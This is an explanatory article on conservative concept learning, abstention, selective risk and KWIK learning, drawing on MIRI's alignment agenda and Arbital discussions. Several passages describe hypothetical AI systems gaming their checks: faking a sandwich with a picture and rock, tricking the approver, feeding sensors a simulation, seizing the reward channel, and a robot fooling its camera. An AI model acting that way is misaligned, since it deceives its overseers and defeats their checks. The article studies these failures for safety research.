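# Conservative concept learning and abstention on novel inputs

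## Why a learner might refuse or ask

Concept learning means working out a rule from examples. A learner, usually a computer program, receives a set of inputs such as photographs, each with a label ("cat" or "not cat"), and must then classify inputs that have no label. Most learners return an answer for every input, even when the examples leave the answer open. Conservative concept learning and abstention are two ways to avoid this. A conservative concept is simple but includes as few things as possible, so doubtful cases fall outside it. A learner that can abstain may answer yes, no or ⊥, where ⊥ means that it gives no classification. If it then asks a person or another authority for the right answer, it makes a query.

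The idea is old in engineering. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. They name medical diagnosis as a field where a classifier that answers only some cases, but answers them reliably, is useful. AI safety researchers took up the idea later with a stricter demand. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

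### Rules that fit the examples

Vidal's *Partial Classification Example* works through a small case from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, and the case contains most of the vocabulary. The learner has to find out on which days a man enjoys his favourite water sport. Days 1 to 4 are labelled and days A to D are not.

| Day | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Label, or verdict of the rules that fit |
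|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | warm | normal | strong | warm | same | enjoyed |
| 2 | sunny | warm | high | strong | warm | same | enjoyed |
| 3 | rainy | cold | high | strong | warm | change | not enjoyed |
| 4 | sunny | warm | high | strong | cool | change | enjoyed |
| A | sunny | warm | normal | strong | cool | change | 6 of 6 accept |
| B | rainy | cold | normal | light | warm | same | 0 of 6 accept |
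| C | sunny | warm | normal | light | warm | same | 3 of 6 accept |
| D | sunny | cold | normal | strong | warm | same | 2 of 6 accept |

The hypothesis class is the set of rules from which the learner may choose. Here it holds every rule that fixes the values of some attributes and ignores the rest, such as "sunny with strong wind". The three enjoyed days differ in humidity, water and forecast, so no rule that fixes any of those fits all three. Strong wind alone also fails, because day 3 had strong wind and was not enjoyed. Six rules remain: sunny; warm; sunny and warm; sunny with strong wind; warm with strong wind; and all three together. They form the version space, the set of rules in the class that agree with every label so far. The term goes back to Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which gave a method for finding all such rules and removing those that new examples contradict, and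 described its use in a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

The six rules agree about days A and B, so those days are settled. The rules split evenly on day C. On day D Vidal goes with the majority and answers "negative", but the four labelled days give no reason to think that a rule is right because more of the other rules agree with it. A stricter learner would abstain on both C and D.

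Even when all six rules agree, their answer is reliable only if the true rule is one of them. The assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class is called realizability. Suppose the man enjoys any sunny day, and also rainy days when the wind is light. This rule fits all four labels, but it contains an "or" and so lies outside the class. He would enjoy day B, but all six rules reject it, and the error cannot be detected from the version space. In other cases the failure is detectable. As *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* points out, the version space can become empty when the true rule is missing from the class, and one mislabelled example can have the same effect.

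Admitting every possible rule would repair this, but the learner would then have to abstain on every day it had not already seen. With three kinds of sky and two values for each other attribute, there are 96 possible days and therefore 2⁹⁶ ways of sorting them into enjoyed and not enjoyed. After four days are labeled, 2⁹² of these rules remain, and for any unlabeled day exactly half of them accept it. To classify new days, the learner needs some prior restriction on the rules or some preference among them.

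### The tank classifier

Taylor and colleagues use the term inductive ambiguity for the problem on day C, where several rules fit the training examples equally well but disagree about a new input. They illustrate it with a parable in which the US army builds a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights) to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does remarkably well. Researchers then notice that all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and that the network is sorting the pictures by brightness.

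Two rules fit those photographs, one about tanks and one about light, but they give different answers for an American tank in the sun, which did not appear in the training set. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can recognize this kind of gap and ask for a label. It also has to choose the right example to ask about, because a label for a sunlit American tank eliminates the brightness rule, while a label for a photograph of medium brightness may only refine it. The learner must also be able to represent both rules. If its hypothesis class can express brightness but nothing about tanks, it will find no disagreement and no reason to ask.

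The story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects its many versions, finds that they contradict one another on nearly every detail, including the decade, the country, whether the tanks were Soviet or just hidden in a wood, and which pictures were sunny. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who put the story into print in 1992, called it a "legend". There was a real project in the early 1960s to recognize tanks in aerial photographs, but such a failure is not mentioned in its 1964 paper or in the later recollections of Laveen Kanal, who worked on it. The story most likely began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in that period that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his guess. The essay conjectures that the talk was about Kanal's project.

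Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, recounts a better-attested case in the same essay. His laboratory photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influence the output, showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

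In the Dreyfus version of the tank story, the network passed a test on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, and failed only on photographs taken later. Held-back photographs share every accidental feature of the original session. Testing on them measures performance under the assumption that inputs in both training and use are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. When the distribution changes between training and use (a distribution shift), the measurement may no longer apply. The same essay cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when it was tested on another collection of photographs. Its author finds the figure somewhat reassuring, because the classifier clearly learned something about cars, and thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. But a drop of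 that size is enough to invalidate any promise about error rates.

Inputs can also shift in response to the learner. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they hear about the classifier, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

### Noise, rival rules and novelty

Doubt about a label has at least three sources, and they call for different remedies.

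One reason is noise. Two patients can have identical test results when only one has the disease, so the right answer is uncertain even for a familiar input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes regions where positive and negative examples overlap, perhaps because the data lack the feature that would separate them. More examples of the same kind do not help, and a query does not help much unless the person answering can see something the learner cannot.

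When several rules fit the training data, a single new label may be enough to decide between them. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the case of a classifier whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs. Any person knows that a wild cat is a cat, but the pictures fit "cat" and "house cat" equally well. The doubt comes from the choice of examples.

The last source, novelty, is an input's distance from the training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions drift, and some people construct inputs to mislead. A separate filter can look for novelty by comparing the input with the training data, without consulting the classifier, whereas looking for noise or rival rules requires using what the learner has inferred from its examples.

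The terms in the literature do not match this division exactly. Hendrickx and colleagues and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguish only "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection". In the Hendrickx survey, ambiguity covers both noise and cases where the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class, such as when a learner restricted to straight lines has to learn a curved boundary. More data of the same kind would not resolve either problem. MIRI's term "inductive ambiguity" means nearly the opposite, a doubt that the right additional example would remove.

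The water-sport table shows that novelty can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Day B is the most novel of the four new days. It differs from the nearest labelled day in three attributes, while A, C and D each differ in one. Yet B is easy to classify, because all six rules reject it. Day C differs from day 1 only in the wind, and it is the hardest of the four. A novelty detector that counted differing attributes would refuse to classify B but would classify C.

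Such a detector is still useful because the hypothesis class may be wrong, as the man who likes rainy days with a light wind shows. Day B is easy only for someone who trusts that class. Answers far from the examples depend more on assumptions that have not been checked against any label.

### What to do with an unsettled input

Suppose the classifier trained on house cats and dogs is given a photograph of a lynx. It can treat the lynx as outside the concept and answer "not a cat", request a label, or extend the concept to the lynx on the judgment that it resembles the known cats in the respects that matter.

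A learner can exclude doubtful inputs from a concept without asking anyone, which is the approach of MIRI's conservative concepts proposal. In MIRI's example, a system that makes sandwiches might wrongly reject some good ones, but it would not accept a toxic one. Whether this policy is safe depends on how the concept is defined. Excluding doubtful mushrooms is prudent if the concept is "safe to eat", but if the concept is "poisonous", the same policy clears them for eating. Whoever uses the policy must first know whether wrongly excluding an input is worse than wrongly including one.

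Asking avoids both errors if the person asked knows the answer and can give it in time. But it takes up that person's attention, so Taylor and colleagues add that the system should query "only when necessary". A learner may also abstain when there is nobody to ask. The lynx then goes unclassified, and a default outcome follows, such as a blank entry in a wildlife survey or a car that stays where it is.

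People extend concepts by judgment all the time, and doing so keeps a learner useful in situations that nobody foresaw. But it depends on the learner's sense of resemblance matching that of the people who supplied the examples. The Dreyfuses used the tank story to attack this assumption. They argued that a network that sorts by shadow could equally well have been following a different definition of the category all along, and that it would need something like a human brain and upbringing to share the human sense of a reasonable generalization. One story cannot support so strong a conclusion, especially a story that probably never happened, but it is still true that examples alone do not determine which resemblances count.

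### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe how a learner that abstains performs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines selective risk as the expected loss from misclassification on accepted predictions, which is the error rate among the answered inputs when every mistake counts the same. El-Yaniv and Wiener write the learner as a classifier f and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the learner answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of error × g(x), divided by the coverage.

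For example, a learner might get 12 of 100 inputs wrong if it answered them all. If it abstains on the 20 it is least confident about, it makes 4 mistakes on the other 80. Its coverage is then 80 per cent and its selective risk is 4/80, or 5 per cent. The 20 refusals prevent 8 errors but also withhold 12 correct answers.

A common method, described in *Classification with Reject Option*, is to abstain when the probability that the classifier assigns to its most likely label falls below a threshold. Suppose raising the threshold reduces the number of answers from 80 to 50 and the number of mistakes from 4 to 1. Selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong, falls from 5 to 2 per cent, but 27 of the 30 extra refusals replace correct answers. The learner now loses nine correct answers for each error it avoids, up from one and a half for the earlier refusals. If the threshold is so high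 that the learner always abstains, it makes no errors but is useless.

Both numbers are averages over some distribution of inputs, so they can change when that distribution shifts, even if the learner stays the same. A hundred trivial errors also affect them as much as a hundred grave ones, unless someone weights errors by severity. Taylor and colleagues object on these grounds to methods guaranteed to be right about 95 per cent of the time, because a good average is not enough where even a single error could be highly undesirable.

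## MIRI's conservative concepts proposal

A photograph classifier sorts whatever photographs it is given, but a system that uses a learned concept to decide what to build chooses its own inputs, and it may choose one that the concept misclassifies. Taylor and colleagues had this use in mind when they proposed research on conservative concepts in the 2016 MIRI agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the agenda's four authors, gives a fuller account in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The problem is to keep a concept both simple and narrow.

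Yudkowsky's first illustration is a guessing game. Someone thinks of a set of numbers and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers". "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple and much narrower, and "all primes between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and narrower again. The narrowest rule is a list of the four numbers, which is not simple at all. A learner that looks only for the simplest rule will accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ because they are odd, although they have little else in common with 3 and 19.

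A heavy penalty for false positives is not enough to make a classifier conservative, because the learner can measure false positives only on labelled examples. A comment under the page proposes a formula that penalizes a wrong acceptance a hundred times as heavily as a wrong rejection and adds a penalty for complexity. "All odd numbers" makes no mistake on the seven labelled numbers, so its only penalty is for complexity, and that penalty is lower than for any narrower rule. A conservative learner also needs a penalty for accepting unlabelled numbers. Earlier in the same discussion, a reader had asked whether the idea amounted to a simple classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers do not know about, so the system has to stay very close to the positive examples.

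### Smiling faces, burritos and screwdrivers

According to Arbital, one very early idea for aligning AI was to train a system on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from the other objects in the training set may also cover tiny molecular smiley faces. A powerful system that maximizes the number of instances would make these, because the same matter yields far more of them, and it might convert everything within reach. A conservative concept could require the smile to be on the head of a human who feels pleasure. The result might still be grim; in Arbital's example, a cautious system produces such smiles with heroin, because using an existing drug is more conservative than inventing one. Yudkowsky claims only that this is closer to the intended goal than molecular smileys, and that conservatism could be one safety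 measure among several.

In the more modest burrito problem, a system sees five burritos and five other objects, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other objects contained botulinum toxin, a rule can separate the two groups without excluding it. The designers could add burritos poisoned with botulinum, ricin or radioactive iodine-131 as negative examples, but they would have to think of every poison in advance. Conservatism reduces this work by relying more on the positive examples. Because those burritos happen to contain no poison, a sufficiently narrow rule also excludes poisons that nobody thought of.

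The rule cannot be as narrow as possible, however, because it would then accept only the five exact arrangements of molecules. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns from 10,000 scanned screwdrivers and 10,000 scans of other things. The designers want a fairly average screwdriver, but the simplest description of a screwdriver may also admit extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper and easier to make. The narrowest description admits only the 10,000 originals, which the system cannot copy to the precision of the scans, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

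The tendency to make tiny screwdrivers follows a general pattern. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an optimizing system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If smaller screwdrivers cost less and the concept places no limit on size, the cheapest acceptable screwdriver is the smallest the machine can make, even if nobody wants a tiny one.

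### Causes and appearances

Two burritos can look identical even if only one is safe to eat. A boundary around images would accept both, however tightly it fit the training images, so Arbital proposes that the system draw the boundary around its model of the objects that caused the images.

A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a small real example that the commenter heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group demonstrated a task to a robot, probably putting a block into a slot, trained the robot to recognize success, and then trained it to produce what it recognized as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be in the slot. The commenter believes that adding data on the robot's joint positions solved the problem.

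More sensors may not be enough against a more capable system. Taylor and colleagues describe a system whose task is to put a sandwich in a room. It might instead hold a printed picture in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person who presses the approval button. They suggest having the system describe each state of the world by features that help predict what it would observe after various actions. Moving the camera would reveal that the picture is paper, so the fake sandwich and the real one would get different descriptions.

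This would still fail if the system disconnected its sensors and plugged in a simulation that showed a sandwich from every angle. Taylor and colleagues therefore add that the chosen features should change slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, it can still look around and find no sandwich, so the features at that moment differ greatly from those of a real sandwich. Features that change slowly could not switch to indicating a sandwich in one step. They consider the idea plausible, but nobody had formalized or tested it when they wrote.

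The labels can mislead in the same way as the sensors. In another example from Arbital, one user waves strawberries and other objects in front of a camera, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. "Strawberry" and "whatever makes that person press the button" both fit every training case, but a system that can influence the person would behave very differently depending on which concept it learned. Conservatism helps only if the system's causal model distinguishes the fruit from the person pressing the button.

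### Conservative planning

A system can use a dangerous method to make a harmless burrito. Conservative planning applies the same preference for the familiar to methods. The system would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than use nanomachinery. In another of Arbital's examples, a system watches human players run around in a computer game and then has to move a box to the end of a room. The system can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground because the players stayed there.

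The restriction is meant as a backup in case other safety measures fail. Suppose a system is told to paint cars pink with little impact on the world, but its measure of impact has a loophole that lets it turn all nearby matter into pink cars. Its plan would include a step such as dismantling stars for materials. Ordinary car painting involves nothing like that step, so a conservative planner would not take it automatically, even though the impact measure had failed.

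Arbital suggests that when an unfamiliar method is better in other respects, the system could flag the unusual step and let the user decide. Conservatism would then determine when the system asks the user, rather than prohibit unfamiliar methods. Arbital notes that this has the standard problems of user checking.

Conservative concepts and conservative plans can also conflict. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor's post on the burrito problem from before the 2016 agenda, raised the case of exact copies. A perfect copy of a training burrito would be the most conservative product, but making one atom by atom requires nanotechnology, while an ordinary cook can make a slightly different burrito by a familiar method. Someone therefore has to decide how much novelty in the product is worth accepting to avoid novelty in the process.

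### Counting what a rule accepts

A computable version of the proposal needs a way to trade a rule's narrowness against its simplicity. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, a cognitive science paper by Tenenbaum, provides one. It assumes that the positive examples are random draws from the concept. If a rule h accepts |h| numbers, each of them has probability 1/|h| of being drawn, and n examples that all fit the rule have probability 1/|h|ⁿ. Smaller sets therefore make the same examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle.

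For Yudkowsky's four positive numbers, with only the numbers from 1 to 100 in play, the calculation is as follows.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Probability of the four examples | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | about 950 times as likely |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | about 2.7 times as likely |
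| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 9.4 times as likely |

The four examples are strong evidence for a low upper limit, because four random odd numbers up to 100 would rarely all fall below 20. They are much weaker evidence for primes over odd numbers, because four random picks from those nine odd numbers could easily all be prime.

The evidence alone favors the bare list. Simplicity has to enter through the prior, the probability that the learner gives each rule before seeing any examples, and the primes are favored overall only if their prior is more than 9.4 times that of the list. This condition is easy to meet. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from a hundred, so a learner that spreads half its belief evenly over all such lists gives each one a prior of about 1 in 7.8 million. A prior of one in a thousand for "primes from 3 to 19" would be nearly 8,000 times higher.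 But the prior depends on what the learner can express briefly. A commenter on Arbital doubts that the primes are simpler than the list, because defining a prime takes longer than listing four numbers and would shorten the description only if there were more examples.

The learner's hypothesis class matters just as much. Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 sets, which include all intervals of consecutive numbers and familiar sets such as the primes, the odd numbers and the powers of two. It has no combinations such as "primes from 3 to 19". Every interval that contains 3 and 19 also contains 4, which the negative examples exclude, so only "all odd numbers" and "all primes" remain. The size principle favours the 25 primes over the 50 odd numbers by 16 to 1, but 97 is in both sets. A learner with this class would therefore be certain that 97 belongs, although no example was close to it.

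The sampling assumption is a bigger problem. In Yudkowsky's game, the learner names the numbers and the other player says yes or no. The answer "yes" to 13 is certain under all four rules in the table, so each rule explains the answers equally well and the factor of 950 disappears. Tenenbaum makes the same point in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* about cases where the learner or a random process chooses the objects for a teacher to label. The learner then has only its prior for choosing among the rules.

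Burritos from real kitchens are closer to what the size principle requires. Suppose a loose rule accepts equal numbers of safe and poisoned burritos. Twenty random draws from that set would all be safe about once in a million tries, so twenty safe examples count heavily against the loose rule, even with no poisoned burritos in the training data. Yudkowsky hopes for this effect. But cooks do not choose evenly among all possible burritos, and *Learning a concept using only positive examples* rejects uniform sampling as too strong an assumption. That assumption would also favour kinds of burrito that vary little, because a set can include them without growing much.

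People seem to use something like the size principle, though they do not simply pick the smallest rule. Tenenbaum showed eight subjects the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 and asked how likely other numbers were to fit the same rule. They rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After seeing only 16, they gave moderate ratings to many numbers. His full model, which averages over all the rules weighted by their probability, accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A learner that always chose the smallest rule accounted for 47 per cent, and was too conservative when there were few examples or several rules had similar sizes.

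### The tightest fit

A second way to compute a conservative concept doesn't use probabilities for rules. The learner measures a few features of each positive example and accepts only inputs whose features fall within the ranges found in those examples. Tenenbaum's example is a doctor's idea of healthy levels of cholesterol and insulin. If people are healthy when both levels lie between a minimum and a maximum, the concept is a rectangle on a graph of the two levels, and the conservative learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its healthy examples.

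If the examples are random healthy people, we can calculate how many the learner needs. We mark off a strip along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides, so that each strip contains a share ε/4 of healthy people. If every strip contains at least one example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four and leaves out at most a share ε of healthy people. The probability that n examples all miss a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/4), so the probability that any of the four strips stays empty is at most 4e^(−nε/4). This bound falls to δ once n reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For ε = δ = 0.05, 351 examples therefore give the learner at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a rectangle that wrongly refuses no more than 5 per cent of healthy people.

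The guarantee against wrong acceptance is much stronger. The learner's rectangle lies inside the true one, so it never accepts an unhealthy person, even if the next patients come from another country or an adversary selects them. The only harm a distribution shift can do is to make the learner refuse more healthy people. Such refusals also become more common as the number of features grows, unless the learner has more examples. With a hundred measurements, the rectangle has two hundred sides, and the same argument calls for about 33,000 examples.

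People also draw rectangles larger than the tightest fit. Tenenbaum gave six subjects 216 such problems, with between 2 and 50 dots on a screen, and their rectangles extended further beyond the dots when the dots were few or widely spread. His model behaves similarly. If n examples span a range r in one measurement, and the learner has no prior preference about scale, a point at a distance d outside that range belongs to the concept with probability (r/(r + d))ⁿ⁻¹. With three examples that span 10 units, a point about 4 units outside the range has an even chance of belonging to the concept. With fifty examples that span the same range, a point has an even chance only 0.14 units outside.

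One-class classifiers, which learn the boundary of a single class from positive examples, are practical relatives of the tightest rectangle. Some fit the smallest sphere that holds most of the examples, using either the original features or transformed ones. Others estimate how common each kind of input is and reject inputs that fall below a threshold. Tenenbaum notes that positive examples alone give no principled way to choose that threshold, which can differ by many orders of magnitude between concepts.

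### When an optimizer searches the accepted set

The guarantee for the tightest rectangle depends on realizability, meaning that the true concept is a rectangle in the features the learner measures. A patient with ideal cholesterol and insulin can still have a tumour. Similarly, a machine that records only a burrito's weight, shape and temperature can accept one containing botulinum, however tight its boundary is. The designers can avoid listing every poison only if poison changes something the machine measures.

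A concept can include harmful objects even when the relevant features are measured. Suppose small burritos in the training set contain little salt and large ones contain more. The smallest rectangle around them also includes a small burrito with as much salt as the largest, a combination that no example had. An ordinary cook may never make one, but a program that searches for extreme designs will try the corners of the rectangle, and the number of corners grows quickly as features are added.

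Low average error gives little protection against such a search. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes one harmful design in a million. A program that examines ten billion harmful designs will find about ten thousand that pass, and if harmful ingredients are cheaper, the cheapest design that passes may well be harmful. The post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* explains why standard theorems do not help. Some assume that test inputs come from the training distribution, but a search for extremes violates that assumption. Theorems about online learning, where labels arrive one at a time, drop the assumption and limit the total number of errors, but they do not control when the errors happen, so one could fall on a decision that matters more than all the rest.

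In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky hopes that a system which stays near the middle of what people have approved will avoid extremes, including options that appear only as it becomes more capable. He accepts that this puts optimization pressure on the definition of "conservative", since a strong optimizer may find a dangerous instance within a simple and fairly narrow concept. He considers a rule that treats an object as exceptional if it is the only conservative instance with some special property the optimizer is looking for. But this rule could treat everything the system plans to make as exceptional, because each object has at least the special property of having been planned.

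Taylor and colleagues find the same weakness in several existing methods. A program that produces whatever its classifier most confidently rates as a screwdriver tends to find adversarial examples, inputs that the classifier judges differently than people would. Researchers can label these inputs and retrain, but the new classifier has its own adversarial examples. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour, still leads by default to a simple rule with extreme cases.

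A generative adversarial network seems more promising, because it trains one program, the generator, to make objects that another, the discriminator, cannot tell from real examples. But telling objects apart is often easier than making them. If the generator lacks the exact shade of paint on the training screwdrivers, the discriminator can reject everything it makes. Training could require the generator to match only the important features, but then a program has to select those features, and that program may have adversarial examples too.

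Jessica Taylor's earlier post proposes limiting the optimization itself. It assumes an idealized learner that has learned how likely an ordinary kitchen is to produce each possible burrito. A nanofactory's "bits of unnaturalness" are the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which it raises any burrito's probability. With k bits, no burrito is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as in the kitchen, so the expected harm is at most 2ᵏ times the kitchen's. For example, if the factory can print only one in eight of the burritos the kitchen would make, and produces those in their natural proportions, k is 3 and the expected harm is at most eight times the kitchen's.

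This bound is useful because nobody has to know which burritos are harmful. Taylor later used similar reasoning in quantilization, a method that chooses at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of actions instead of taking the best one. If acting at random would cause little expected harm, choosing from the top 1 per cent can multiply that harm by at most a hundred.

A strict bound could paralyse the system, because any new way of making burritos yields objects that kitchens almost never produced, most of them harmless. The bound also weakens as burritos accumulate. A thousand independent burritos at 3 bits each make 3,000 bits, and a bound of 2³⁰⁰⁰ times the ordinary harm is worthless. Taylor adds that a long series of burritos could reveal the factory's probabilities to an observer, and that these probabilities might encode a dangerous message.

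The training examples can also share an accidental feature. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagines that all the training burritos date from a period when cosmic rays had raised the level of radioactive carbon in food. Once the radiation has faded, no ordinary burrito matches them. A burrito full of nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon would match the old level, and would count as more natural than a normal one. Taylor replied that the nanomachines themselves would be unnatural. Armstrong answered that bits of tin foil had sometimes ended up in the examples, so the learner would accept metal but had no examples with low radioactivity. He concedes that the story is contrived. It is another form of the tank problem, because the learner treats an accident common to all the examples as a requirement, and a conservative learner applies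 that requirement more strictly than an ordinary one.

### Whether caution needs separate work

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Taylor and colleagues credit with seeding many of their ideas, raised the most direct challenge. Christiano (2016) suggested that a system should consider many hypotheses about what a burrito is and make the object most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like object. A tiny screwdriver might score highly on one hypothesis and badly on others, so a system uncertain about which hypothesis was right would avoid making it.

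Yudkowsky doubted that this was enough. If the training set labels fresh burritos as good and stale ones as bad, a system might try to make burritos fresher than any in the training set. He saw no assurance that the system's mixture of hypotheses would include the possibility that a burrito can be too fresh. The system might also model how people recognize burritos, then design a strange object whose appearance makes them completely certain it is a burrito. He allowed that a learner able to consider many hypotheses might turn out to be conservative in practice.

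Three days later, Christiano (2016) separated two problems. In the first, the system has a fixed set of examples and must extend the concept as people would wish, which he felt "hopeless" about. In the second, some process can examine an object and judge whether it is a burrito, and the system only has to avoid mistakes about that judgement. He thought conservatism needed no special work in this second case. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a learner can earn a high reward by making only definite burritos, so ordinary training already favours caution.

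Yudkowsky replied that a system could get around the judge by seizing the channel that delivers the reward, or by using a poison that the judge's builders did not know about. He also thought that generalizing narrowly from sample burritos was much simpler than defining an ideal judge, who would have to recognize every poison that people could detect with enough computing power.

Christiano thinks the outcome depends on how much stronger the judge must be than the producer. He is optimistic if a modest advantage is enough. The judge needs to check only about 1 per cent of cases, so it can use fifty times the producer's resources on each and still increase total resource use by only half. It can also assess plans before anyone carries them out and inspect the producer's computation. He did not claim to have shown that these advantages are enough, and he called the question the biggest open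 problem for his approach.

Conservatism therefore relies on typical examples and on features that reveal harm. Christiano's learner needs no special caution if its judge reliably recognizes harm, and training with such a judge would also correct mistakes that a fixed set of examples leaves in place. But if the judge rates a poisoned burrito as definitely a burrito, rewarding definite burritos will not exclude it. The reward also does not ensure that the learner makes its mistakes in training, before one of them matters.

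### An unsettled definition

Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts are a natural kind, a category with some unity of its own. The number game gives grounds for this doubt, because "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" are both simple and narrow, and there is no obvious principle for deciding how much extra complexity is worth accepting to exclude 9 and 15.

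One definition they offer would avoid the trade-off by making a conservative concept the set of things that are unambiguously positive. In the number game, these are the numbers that every remaining rule accepts. If the learner may choose only among the two sets of odd numbers and the primes from 3 to 19, the concept includes 7, 11 and 17 as well as the four examples. If the hypothesis class also includes the bare list of examples, the concept excludes those three numbers and the learner can accept nothing new. Choosing the hypothesis class therefore means deciding how far to generalize.

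Later work has approached conservatism through a system's motives as well as its categories. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes imagines a human assistant, Ahmed, who is sometimes surprised and confused and sometimes torn about what to do. At such times, Byrnes would want Ahmed to stop and ask, or at least to do only what seems clearly good in all respects. He thinks designers could probably instil similar behaviour in AI systems that work somewhat like the human neocortex. Such a system would have to notice its own confusion or conflict whenever a burrito might be harmful, but it would not need a predefined boundary around the concept of a burrito.

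## KWIK learning, which answers only when certain

To ask for help at the right moments, a learner must be able to tell which answers its examples already settle. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning makes this a formal requirement. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) took the idea from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and observing the results. Some of these programs, such as Rmax, separate the situations whose outcomes they can already predict from those they still have to explore, and the proofs that they learn efficiently depend on this separation. Li and colleagues worked out what a learner must guarantee for such proofs to hold. Every answer it gives must be accurate, and it may decline to answer only a limited number of times.

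### The protocol

Before a run begins, the learner knows the hypothesis class H and two tolerances: ε, the largest error that still counts as accurate, and δ, the acceptable probability of failure. An adversary secretly picks the true rule h* from H. Then the following steps repeat:

1. The adversary picks any input x and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner gives an answer or outputs ⊥.
3. If it answers, the answer must lie within ε of the true value h*(x). One answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
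4. If it outputs ⊥, it observes the true value, or a noisy reading of it, and can learn from what it sees.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of ⊥s must stay within a bound B(ε, δ), ideally a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Applying δ to the whole run is much stricter than applying it to each answer. A learner with a 99 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 independent answers gets all of them right only 37 per cent of the time.

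Li and colleagues compare KWIK with two older protocols. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), the learner receives labels for an initial batch of inputs and must then be accurate on new inputs from the same fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary picks the inputs and the learner must answer all of them, but it is told the right answer whenever it is wrong and only has to limit its total number of mistakes. KWIK combines the strict accuracy of PAC learning with the adversary of the mistake-bound model. Like the mistake-bound model, it limits only a total, in this case the total number of queries, so a KWIK learner may answer a million inputs in a row and then have to query the next one.

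### Three paths and a hidden price list

In Li and colleagues' motivating example, a program repeatedly travels through a network by one of three paths and tries to find the one with the lowest cost. Each edge of the network has three known features. Its cost is a weighted sum of those features, with hidden weights w = [1, 2, 0], so the second feature counts double and the third has no effect.

| Path | Edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] | What follows from one trip on the middle path |
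|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1,1,1], two [0,0,1] | 12 | 14 | not settled |
| Middle | four [1,1,1], one [1,0,0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1,1,1], one [0,1,1], one [0,0,0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The program starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges, and observes that [1,1,1] costs 3 and [1,0,0] costs 1. An ordinary regression program might settle on the weights [1,1,1], which fit both costs exactly. It would then estimate 14 for each of the other paths and stay on the middle one forever, never crossing the edges that could correct its estimates.

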